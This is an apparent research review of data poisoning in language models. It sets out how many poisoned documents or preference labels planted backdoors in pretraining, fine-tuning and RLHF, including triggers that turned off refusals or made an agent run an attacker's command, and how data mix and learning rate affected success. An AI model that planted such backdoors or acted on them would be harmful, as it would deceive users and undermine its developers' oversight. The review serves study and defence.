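# Few-sample poisoning and the limits of bounding influence by share of training data

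## Why a small share of the data was expected to mean a small influence

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the person supplying the data wants. Large language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, are especially exposed because their developers train them on material that strangers wrote. Much of that material comes from the open web, where anyone can publish, and a smaller part comes from people who rate or compare the model's answers. A contributor is anyone whose documents, ratings or comparisons enter the training data, and their share is the number of items they supplied divided by the total number of items.

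Experiments since 2025 have undercut the long-held assumption that a contributor's influence on a model is roughly proportional to their share of the training data. Under that assumption, someone who wrote a ten-millionth of the data would have about a ten-millionth of the influence, and any one person's influence would keep shrinking as training sets grew. The assumption was sensible, and finding the weak step in the reasoning behind it takes some background on training and a little arithmetic.

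### How training data shapes a model

Training has two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss measures how poor each prediction is, and the training procedure lowers the average loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Zhang, Rando and colleagues explain in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) that pretraining gives a model general capabilities but leaves it hard to use in real applications. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant.

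Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. Developers also use preference data, which they collect by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability $\sigma(r(y)-r(y'))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(a)=e^a/(1+e^a)$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when $y$ scores 2 higher than $y'$. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation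 (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that, in either case, the standard method pools everyone's comparisons and produces one model for everybody.

A poisoner can target any of these stages. Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Other attacks need no trigger. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favour one product over another, or to get a factual comparison wrong, for any user who asked.

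The standard measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the fraction of test inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. If testers add the trigger to 300 prompts and the model misbehaves on 270 of them, the rate is 90%. For behaviours that come in degrees, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate as the average score across outputs, with each output scored from 0 to 1.

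### The bound, starting from a simple mean

The belief about shares can be written as a proportional influence bound. Under this bound, a contributor who supplies $k$ of the $N$ training items can change the model by at most $C \cdot k/N$, where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $N$.

The simplest case is the mean of $N$ ratings, each between 0 and 1, where one contributor controls $k$ of them. Changing one rating moves the sum by at most 1, so changing $k$ ratings moves the sum by at most $k$ and the mean by at most $k/N$. A contributor with 250 ratings out of 10 million can therefore move the mean by at most 0.000025, and can reach that maximum only by switching all 250 from one end of the scale to the other. Here $C$ is 1, and the bound holds whatever the other ratings are.

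A language model is obviously not a mean, but developers do train it on one. Write $\varepsilon$ for the contributor's share, $L_P$ for the average loss on everyone else's data and $L_Q$ for the average loss on the contributor's. Training then minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L_P(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L_Q(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The contributor's items carry weight $\varepsilon$, just as the 250 ratings did. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, work out how far the parameters move from the clean optimum $\theta_0$ when the losses are smooth and the clean loss curves upwards in every direction around that point:

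$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0=-\varepsilon H^{-1}g+O(\varepsilon^2).$$

The vector $g$ measures how strongly the contributor's items pull on the parameters at $\theta_0$, and the matrix $H$ measures how steeply the clean loss rises in each direction. When the share is small, the shift is proportional to the share and the damage to clean performance is proportional to its square, so a tenth of the share does a hundredth of the damage. The mean is a special case in which the loss is half the squared distance from each rating. $H$ is then 1, and the formula gives $\varepsilon$ times the gap between the contributor's average rating and everyone else's.

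An older line of work leads to the same conclusion. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, defined notions of stability for learning algorithms and used them to bound the error on new data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) proves a theorem in this tradition, that replacing one of $n$ training examples changes the trained model's loss on any example by at most $4L^2/(\mu n)$. Here $L$ bounds how fast the loss can change as the parameters change, and $\mu$ is a minimum curvature. Replacing $k$ examples one after another therefore changes the loss by at most $(4L^2/\mu)\cdot k/n$. This is the proportional influence bound with $C=4L^2/\mu$, and it holds for every input.

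The theorem does not generally apply to large neural networks, because it requires the loss on each example to curve upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction the parameters could move. Where the objective is nearly flat, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, a small change to one example's term can move the minimum a long way. The same effect appears in the formula of Halder and colleagues through $H^{-1}$. If the curvature in some direction is a thousand times smaller, the same pull produces a shift a thousand times larger. Parameters that matter only for a handful of unusual inputs are natural candidates for such shifts, because so little of the data constrains them.

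The training objective is an average, so a contributor with a small share of the data has little weight in it. Deriving the bound from this requires the extra assumption that the model's answer to every input behaves like that average, with the same constant for all inputs. A contributor could have a negligible effect on typical inputs and still decide the answer to a particular one.

Some evidence suggests that the smooth theory fails in practice even for overall quality. Halder and colleagues corrupted a controlled fraction of the pretraining text of small language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. Under the smooth theory, the damage would grow with the square of the corrupted fraction. Their measurements instead fit a power law with a non-integer exponent, which drifted with model size and training time. They hypothesize that this happens because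 the curvatures vary widely and many directions are nearly flat. The corruption was random and the fractions were larger than in backdoor experiments, so the finding bears on the smoothness assumption but not on targeted attacks.

In the theory of learning from preference data, the corresponding assumption is called coverage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can alter up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the comparisons. When the comparisons cover all directions of the feature space well, the paper's algorithm loses performance almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under weaker coverage, the guarantee weakens to roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ or $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. For a share of 0.000025, ignoring constants, these are 0.005 and about 0.07, which are 200 times and nearly 3,000 times the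 proportional figure. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) states that the linear guarantee is available only when the data cover every direction. These are upper bounds, and the actual harm may be well below them, but they are for algorithms built to withstand tampering, which ordinary RLHF is not.

### Why the bound appeals to designers of shared systems

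Besides security, another reason to want the bound arises when one AI system is built for many principals, the people whose preferences it is meant to serve. Principals who disagree have a motive to exaggerate. Suppose someone would honestly rate a behaviour 0.6 and expects everyone else to average 0.3. Reporting 1 instead moves the mean closer to 0.6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators in general as strategic agents once they understand how the developer combines their answers.

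One response is to look for a rule under which labelers never gain by lying, which economists call a strategyproof rule. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof RLHF method can end up with as little as $1/m$ of the achievable social welfare when there are $m$ labelers, or a hundredth with a hundred labelers.

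A weaker goal, approximate incentive compatibility, is therefore attractive. It requires only that nobody can gain more than some small amount by misreporting, whatever the others report. Achieving it takes little beyond the proportional influence bound. If a principal's reports can move the outcome by at most $C$ times their share, and their satisfaction changes by at most $B$ for each unit the outcome moves, then lying gains them at most $B \cdot C$ times their share. The exaggerator above, with one rating among 10 million, raises the mean by 0.4 divided by 10 million, or 0.00000004. Almost any drawback of lying, including the effort of working out which lie to tell, outweighs the gain from so small a change.

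*Mechanism Design in Large Games* (2012) traces the idea to a 1976 result that market equilibria are approximately strategyproof in large economies. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, derived it from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output of a computation. People with a limited effect on the outcome have a limited incentive to lie. Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, quantify this incentive. If changing one report alters anyone's expected utility by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$, then on a utility scale from 0 to 1 nobody gains more than $2\epsilon$ by lying, and a coalition of $k$ people gains at most about $2k\epsilon$ if $k\epsilon$ is small. The mechanism needs no payments or policing. Pai and Roth also note the drawback that if no report makes much difference, every report is approximately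 optimal, including careless and dishonest ones.

All of this depends on each person's effect being small, which differential privacy enforces by design but ordinary preference training does not. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which a single strategic labeler makes the output of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that no one, not even the labeler, cares about. This is a theoretical worst case, but it resembles the flat valley in that the labeler pushes where nobody else is pushing back.

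### Attackers measured in percentages

Poisoning researchers mostly worked with shares too. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers, define the poison rate as the number of poisoned training items divided by the total number, and judge an attack's efficiency by plotting its success against that rate. *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data, likewise reports an injection ratio. Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens per trillion. The effects of three of their four attacks measurably survived post-training, and those of the simplest, which made the model produce gibberish on cue, survived even at 0.001%.

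Those percentages are small, but the experiments could not show whether the effect depended on the share of poisoned data or the number of poisoned tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, all on the same 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens.

Some papers did report counts. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that about a hundred poisoned examples were enough to attack a fine-tuned model effectively. But a count from one dataset doesn't show whether the same hundred would work in a dataset fifty times larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that none of the earlier studies of post-training attacks they reviewed had tested how success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

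Stating an attacker's strength as a percentage of the training data also implies that larger models are harder to poison. Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters gets 260 billion tokens. An attacker who needs 0.1% of that must plant 260 million tokens, and more for a bigger model. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has called the percentage assumption unrealistic because it leads experimenters to study volumes of poisoned text that would probably never exist.

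One attack, however successful, would not refute the bound. If 250 items among 10 million produced an attack success rate of 100%, a defender of the bound could set $C$ to 40,000, although a constant that large puts no limit on anyone whose share is 0.0025% or more. A better test is to hold the number of planted items fixed and let $N$ grow. Under the bound, twenty times as much data cuts the largest possible effect to a twentieth. If the effect stays the same instead, $C$ has to grow in proportion to $N$, so it is not a constant and the bound fails. Souly and colleagues reported that the effect of 250 documents did stay the same as the dataset grew.

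## Pretraining experiments in which 250 documents were enough

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published their results in October 2025. They trained language models from scratch at four sizes (600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters) and gave each the usual 20 or so tokens of text per parameter, from about 12 billion tokens for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Model size and dataset size rise together under this recipe, so the team also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

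### A backdoor that produces gibberish

The team reused the gibberish backdoor of Zhang and colleagues because researchers can spot gibberish in a model that has just finished pretraining. To check whether a trigger makes a model obey harmful requests, they would first have to train the model to refuse them.

The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They let each model continue 300 clean text excerpts, once with the trigger appended and once without, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was already visibly degraded at that point.

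Models of every size acquired the backdoor with 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. By the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

Anthropic's charts of the same runs show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the three larger models, even though the poisoned share of its data was about 22 times the largest model's. With 500 documents the gap closed, and all four sizes ended with increases between about 355 and 460.

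The point at which the backdoor appears is more informative than these final levels, because a model that is already producing gibberish has little room to get worse. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 documents may have had only slightly too few. The climb began after between 100 and 200 documents in the 2-billion model and between 150 and 250 in the 600-million model. In each of these two smaller models, it began at about the same count whether the team had halved or doubled the clean text.

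That within-size comparison deserves more attention than the headline result. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, so extra clean data could be diluting the poison while extra parameters make up for it. Holding model size fixed rules out that possibility, but only over a fourfold range of clean data. The 22-fold range supports the slightly different conclusion that enlarging model and dataset together by the usual recipe gives a developer no protection against poisoning.

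Either way, the result counts against the proportional influence bound. To cover the 13-billion-parameter model as well as the smallest one, the constant $C$ would have to be at least 22 times larger than for the smallest model alone. Replacing the share with the number of poisoned documents in the same formula does not solve the problem. If the effect were proportional to that number, 100 documents would have had two-fifths of the effect of 250, which in the larger models means an increase of at least 160. The actual increase was close to zero. The effect appears to switch on at a threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

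It is also unclear whether the attack needed 250 poisoned documents or 420,000 poisoned tokens, because the documents were all of broadly similar length, averaging 1,680 tokens. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could be sure of getting one web page into the training data could make the page longer.

On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models' perplexity stayed low and flat throughout. This fits Halder and colleagues' finding that damage to overall quality grows with the corrupted fraction, since corrupting a few millionths of the data should do almost no damage. The bound may still describe a contributor's effect on ordinary prompts, though it fails badly for prompts containing the trigger.

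### Switching from English to German

Gibberish might be unusually easy to teach because it is a collapse of the model's output. Souly and colleagues therefore planted a second behaviour, in which the trigger makes the model switch from English to German and carry on sensibly. To save computing time, they resumed pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia from its halfway checkpoint. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints saved throughout training.

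In this extra training, the model updated its parameters after each batch of 1,024 items. The team varied the poisoned share of the training from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many items in a poisoned batch were poisoned and how often poisoned batches appeared. Runs with very different shares reached similar attack success rates once the model had seen the same number of poisoned items.

The one systematic exception was that the model needed more poisoned items when the team packed them more densely into batches. The team tentatively suggests that the model has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned items contribute to only one update if they are all in the same batch, but to fifty if they are spread over fifty batches. Documents scattered around the web would normally end up thinly spread across batches, so this effect doesn't help a defender.

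In another test, the team took three checkpoints that had trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and gave each a few batches made up entirely of poison. At the same learning rate (the size of the step the model takes at each update), all three reached a high attack success rate after about four batches, so a fourfold difference in earlier clean training had not made the model harder to poison. But four batches hold about 4,100 items, far more than 250. The figure of 250 is not a general constant, because the number required depends heavily on the behaviour and on how the poison is delivered.

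### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 items

The supervised fine-tuning experiments covered the widest range of dataset sizes, since fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta, and tried to make it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They increased the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 items. Attack success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned items, and the amount of clean data had little effect. One model fine-tuned on 1,000 items, including 100 poisoned ones, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

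They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model that outsiders can fine-tune only through the company's service. When they planted the language switch in it, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned items, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 items. Ninety items are less than 0.1% of the largest dataset.

To describe the weak dependence on dataset size, the team fitted formulas by symbolic regression, a computer search through equations built from a chosen list of operations. For Llama, with $n$ items of which $\beta$ are poisoned, the search returned

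$$\text{ASR}=0.86\cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. The exponent is the important part. With no poison, $0.86^{\beta}$ is 1 and the predicted success rate is 0.86 divided by $n$, which is practically zero. Each poisoned item shrinks the exponent by 14%. Once it is close to zero, $n$ raised to that power is close to 1 even for a large $n$, and the dataset size hardly matters.

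With $\beta = 20$ poisoned items, $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.049. If there are $n = 1{,}000$ items in total, $1{,}000^{-0.049}$ is about 0.71, and multiplying by 0.86 gives a success rate of 61%. With 100,000 items, the success rate is 49%, so a hundredfold increase in data lowers it by 12 percentage points. To get back to 61%, the attacker has to restore $0.86^{\beta}\ln n$ to its old value. Since $\ln n$ has grown by a factor of 5/3, this takes $\ln(5/3)/\ln(1/0.86)$, or about 3.4, extra poisoned items.

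| Items in the dataset | Success with 20 poisoned items | Poisoned items needed for 61% | Poisoned items at a constant 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 55% | about 22 | 200 |
| 100,000 | 49% | about 23 | 2,000 |

The requirement grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$, so Souly and colleagues call the number "near-constant". In their fit to the Pythia runs, the requirement does not depend on $n$.

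They also warn against relying on these equations. Many functions fit about equally well over the range they tested, and a small change to the data or to the list of permitted operations can produce a different formula. They call the results "trends" rather than "laws".

The formulas also fail to match some of the team's own runs. The Llama formula can never exceed 86%, yet the model with 100 poisoned items reached 96%. For the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo, the published formula is $(2/n)^{0.9^{\beta}}$. It predicts 80% at about 32 poisoned items for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, but the runs needed 50 to 90. Rounding might explain the gap, because a base of 0.94 would also appear as 0.9 and would give 54 and 63. The fits are probably reliable evidence that the dependence on $n$ is weak, but they are not reliable for particular counts or for extrapolating to datasets a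 million times larger.

Training settings mattered more than dataset size. In the GPT-3.5-turbo runs with 1,000 items, lowering the learning rate from the highest setting to the lowest raised the number of poisoned items needed for 80% success by 350%, from 20 to 90. Under the Llama formula, a hundredfold increase in data raises the number needed by about 17%.

The Llama attacks also depended on the order of the data, and worked best when the poison was spread evenly through training. Poison at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean items that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked with 100 items but not with 20, and it failed at either count when the learning rate declined towards the end, as it does in many training schedules. Models that had gone through less clean fine-tuning beforehand also needed fewer poisoned items at the end, which the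 team could not explain. Since the quantity of clean data did matter in that arrangement, the finding that the number of poisoned items needed is nearly constant applies to poison mixed throughout the training data.

Others have reproduced the fine-tuning result on a smaller scale. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) found a threshold near 50 poisoned items that barely changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 items or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compared models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters and found that the larger one needed fewer poisoned examples. The study used three random seeds for most of the low counts of poisoned examples and one for the high counts, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

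### What the additional clean data contained

Very little of this clean data had any bearing on the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues do not report searching their pretraining text for the trigger, but it was an odd string that ordinary documents would hardly ever contain. Another 248 billion tokens without the trigger give a model no evidence about what normally follows it. Poisoned documents made up close to 100% of the documents containing the trigger at every dataset size.

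Similarly, the fine-tuning datasets included one clean harmful question with a refusal for every poisoned item. A dataset of 100,000 items with 20 poisoned ones therefore had 20 refusals and 99,960 harmless instructions. As the dataset grew, only the number of harmless instructions increased, and the poisoned items always made up half of the harmful questions. Tan and colleagues matched their data in the same way. These experiments are good evidence that unrelated data does not dilute a backdoor, but they don't show what related data would do.

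Clean data related to a backdoor can either resemble the poisoned items but lack the trigger, or contain the trigger followed by normal behaviour. Two groups tested the first kind in 2026, and neither found that it offered much protection.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the model issue an extra, malicious command alongside the one the user wanted. Every poisoned conversation was an altered copy of a clean one, so the clean data was as similar to the poison as possible. Over 161 runs, the team used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

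No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the dataset. Backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and the poisoned share of the data did not predict whether one formed. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in random seed ended with attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority. The model learned from the clean data when not to misbehave, which helped the attacker. The study's main weakness as evidence about dilution is that the amount of clean data varied only about fourfold.

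Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stronger version of this effect, in which clean data created the backdoor. They used the fact that a language model can pass on a trait to another copy of itself through data that seems unrelated to the trait. They told an 8-billion-parameter model to always answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers in response to prompts that mentioned a particular user name. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German.

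The copy never answered in German, even when a question mentioned the name. When the team added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the copy gave German answers to 72% of the questions that mentioned the name and to none of the others. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so longer training was not the cause. The type of added data also mattered, because the rate was 0% when general instructions replaced the 100,000 added lists.

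The team's explanation is that the poisoned lists leave two possible causes for the German trait, the number task and the user name, because both are present every time. A model trained only on these lists attributes the trait mostly to the task, and the task is absent from ordinary conversation. Clean number lists show that the task can occur without the trait, which leaves the name as the cause. They express this in a small regression model, where the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger is

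$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}.$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean items, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively. The team sets them to 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned items and no clean data, $L$ is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean items raises it to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned items, no amount of clean data can raise $L$ above about 0.06.

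So under this equation, an attack also needs a minimum number of poisoned items. In the experiments with 100,000 clean lists, poisoning the 8-billion-parameter model took about 500. Clarke and colleagues treat the equation as a simplified hypothesis, and it cannot explain why a large enough number of poisoned items sometimes works without any clean data.

They also found that once clean data was so plentiful that the average batch held less than one poisoned item, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. This may be specific to their setup. In the largest pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, the backdoor formed even though there was only one poisoned document per billion tokens and nearly every batch had none.

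Neither Souly and colleagues nor Clarke and colleagues deliberately added clean items that contained the trigger and showed normal behaviour after it. That would be the most direct test of dilution, because those items contradict the poison and reduce its share of the documents containing the trigger. If a few thousand of them cancelled the effect of 250 poisoned documents, that share would matter. A developer who does not know the trigger could not write such items as a defence.

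### Later clean training and harder behaviours

Clean data that arrives after the poison can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining the language-switching Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate slowly declined. How fast it declined depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even though all the models had started at nearly 100%. In the Llama experiments with the poison at the beginning, training on 100,000 clean items brought the success rate close to zero.

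They also simulated alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful behaviour. German output stood in for harmful output, so they trained the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut the rate on Pythia almost to zero. This test favoured the defender because the examples, although they did not contain the trigger, targeted the exact behaviour that the team had planted, which a real developer might not know. The team did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

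The most common objection to drawing practical conclusions from the number 250 is that the behaviours were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that getting models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish does not show that 250 documents could teach a far larger model a complex policy for leaking data. Anthropic expressed much the same reservation when it announced the results.

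*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for the objection. Three members of the team had also worked on the 250-document experiments or the earlier work on gibberish. The team again poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The team gave the agent 32 attempts at each test prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command.

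With 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0% in all five runs. The runs covered models of 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters and two types of trigger. They cannot show whether the models never learned the behaviour or lost it in post-training.

Much larger doses did work, and they worked better in larger models. With roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, making up 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset, a trigger made of ordinary text succeeded on 13% of prompts in the smallest model, 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest. All three models had the same data, so the number and share of poisoned documents were constant and the difference comes from model size. This supports the suspicion that larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples hid some of the effect of dilution in the 72-model experiment.

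It is still unknown whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough for this harder behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained models of different sizes with 50,000 poisoned documents each, using a rare string as the trigger and increasing the clean data with model size. The success rates were 0.6% with 15 billion tokens, 20.8% with 40 billion and 0.8% with 100 billion, which fits neither a constant count nor a constant share. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the 20.8% could easily be noise. With ten times as many poisoned documents, three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 3.8% to 20%.

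## Backdoors planted through annotators' preference labels

In the pretraining and fine-tuning experiments, the attacker wrote the text that the model learned to imitate. Annotators who compare answers have less control, because they can only choose the better of two answers, usually both written by the model, and the effect of their choice depends on training they can't change. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) was the first full demonstration that annotators can still plant a general backdoor. The trigger was meant to make an assistant comply with any harmful request, including requests on topics absent from the poisoned data.

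### From the reward model to the assistant

Rando and Tramèr used a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which people had chosen the less harmful of two answers. The person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers. To simulate dishonest annotators, the researchers added the trigger to a random subset of the prompts and swapped their labels, so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the preferred answers, including the poisoned ones, and then trained reward models on the comparisons.

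They tested each reward model on about 2,200 new comparisons. A model's accuracy is the fraction of these comparisons in which it scored the less harmful answer higher.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy with trigger, 7B | Accuracy with trigger, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | about 210 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 430 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
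| 4% | about 1,700 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | about 4,250 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73% and 77% at every dose, so ordinary testing would have found nothing wrong. A reward model that is right 74% of the time would score 26% if it reversed every judgement when the trigger was present, so the models at the bottom of the table had reversed almost completely. At a dose of 0.5%, the smaller model's accuracy with the trigger had fallen about two-thirds of the way to full reversal.

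The second stage was much harder to poison. Rando and Tramèr used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with prompts from the same dataset and a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. After one pass through the data, the backdoor appeared in assistants of both sizes when 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, and it was stronger at 10%. At lower rates the assistants stayed safe. Rando and Tramèr thought an attacker probably could not poison as much as 5% of the comparisons in practice, and described RLHF as surprisingly robust.

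### Whether reinforcement learning dilutes the poison

A plausible explanation is that the attacker does not control what the assistant writes during reinforcement learning. The reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the assistant produces one. The trigger also appears only in the poisoned prompts, so at a 0.5% share the assistant can learn that harmful answers are rewarded from just one prompt in 200. The penalty for drifting also discourages the shift toward harmful answers.

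Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Raising the poisoning rate from 4% to 5% barely changed the 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy with the trigger, yet the backdoor reached the assistant only at 5%. A badly corrupted reward model was evidently not enough to transfer the backdoor. The attack also succeeded at 3% when PPO ran for two passes, as expected if the assistant had only needed more training on triggered prompts.

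Two passes at 3% poisoning produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, although the assistant was trained on triggered prompts more often (about 2,550 times against 2,130). Rando and Tramèr therefore suggested that the poisoning rate matters more than the absolute number of poisoned prompts seen. This seems too strong, because seeing 1,280 prompts twice is not the same as seeing 2,550 different ones, and the reward model was also less thoroughly corrupted in the 3% run.

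One suggested reason that RLHF resists poisoning is that it already has to cope with honest annotators who often disagree. But about 210 poisoned labels were enough to corrupt the reward model, which is the part that learns from them.

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, found that reinforcement learning can amplify poison. They poisoned both the initial fine-tuning data and the preference comparisons to make an assistant mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably, without any trigger. In their version of reinforcement learning, the assistant writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the assistant trains on it. They repeated this three times. Of 24 attacks, 18 succeeded. In 10 of the 12 attacks that aimed for favourable mentions, the assistant ended up producing one for at least 95% of test prompts.

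The attack succeeded whenever the assistant, before reinforcement learning, already gave the kind of answer the attacker wanted more than 5.3% of the time. A starting rate like this helps because each batch is then likely to contain such an answer for the poisoned reward model to pick out. If each answer independently has a 5.3% chance of being the wanted kind, a batch of 32 contains at least one about 83% of the time, compared with 3% at a starting rate of 0.1%. Poisoning the reward model also mattered, because when the team used a clean one to choose among the poisoned assistant's answers, it selected few of the wanted kind until they were already in the majority.

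"Dilution" is probably the wrong word, because reinforcement learning strengthens a planted behaviour that the assistant already shows and the reward model favours. It can do little to strengthen a behaviour that almost never occurs, and an assistant that has learned to refuse harmful requests is close to that case.

Some attacks at this stage have succeeded with less than 5%. *RLHFPoison* (2023) reports that its attack, which made answers longer, failed at 1% and needed at least 3%. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) succeeded at 1% using PPO on the same Anthropic comparisons. With a single fixed trigger, a model with 2 billion parameters gave harmful answers to 62.5% of triggered requests when 1% of the data was poisoned, and to 70.1% when 10% was. Without the trigger, the rate was about 23%. They poisoned and tested only requests with violent intent, which may have made the task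 easier. Rando and Tramèr had similarly found that 3% was enough in one pass when all the poisoned examples concerned murder, though that backdoor seldom worked on other topics.

All three studies of PPO varied the share of poisoned data within a dataset of fixed size, so the number of poisoned examples changed with the share. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned 1% of a dataset of 349,000 comparisons and 4.6% of one with 44,000, but the two datasets covered different tasks, so comparing them does not separate the effect of number from that of share either.

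### Poisoning without a separate reward model

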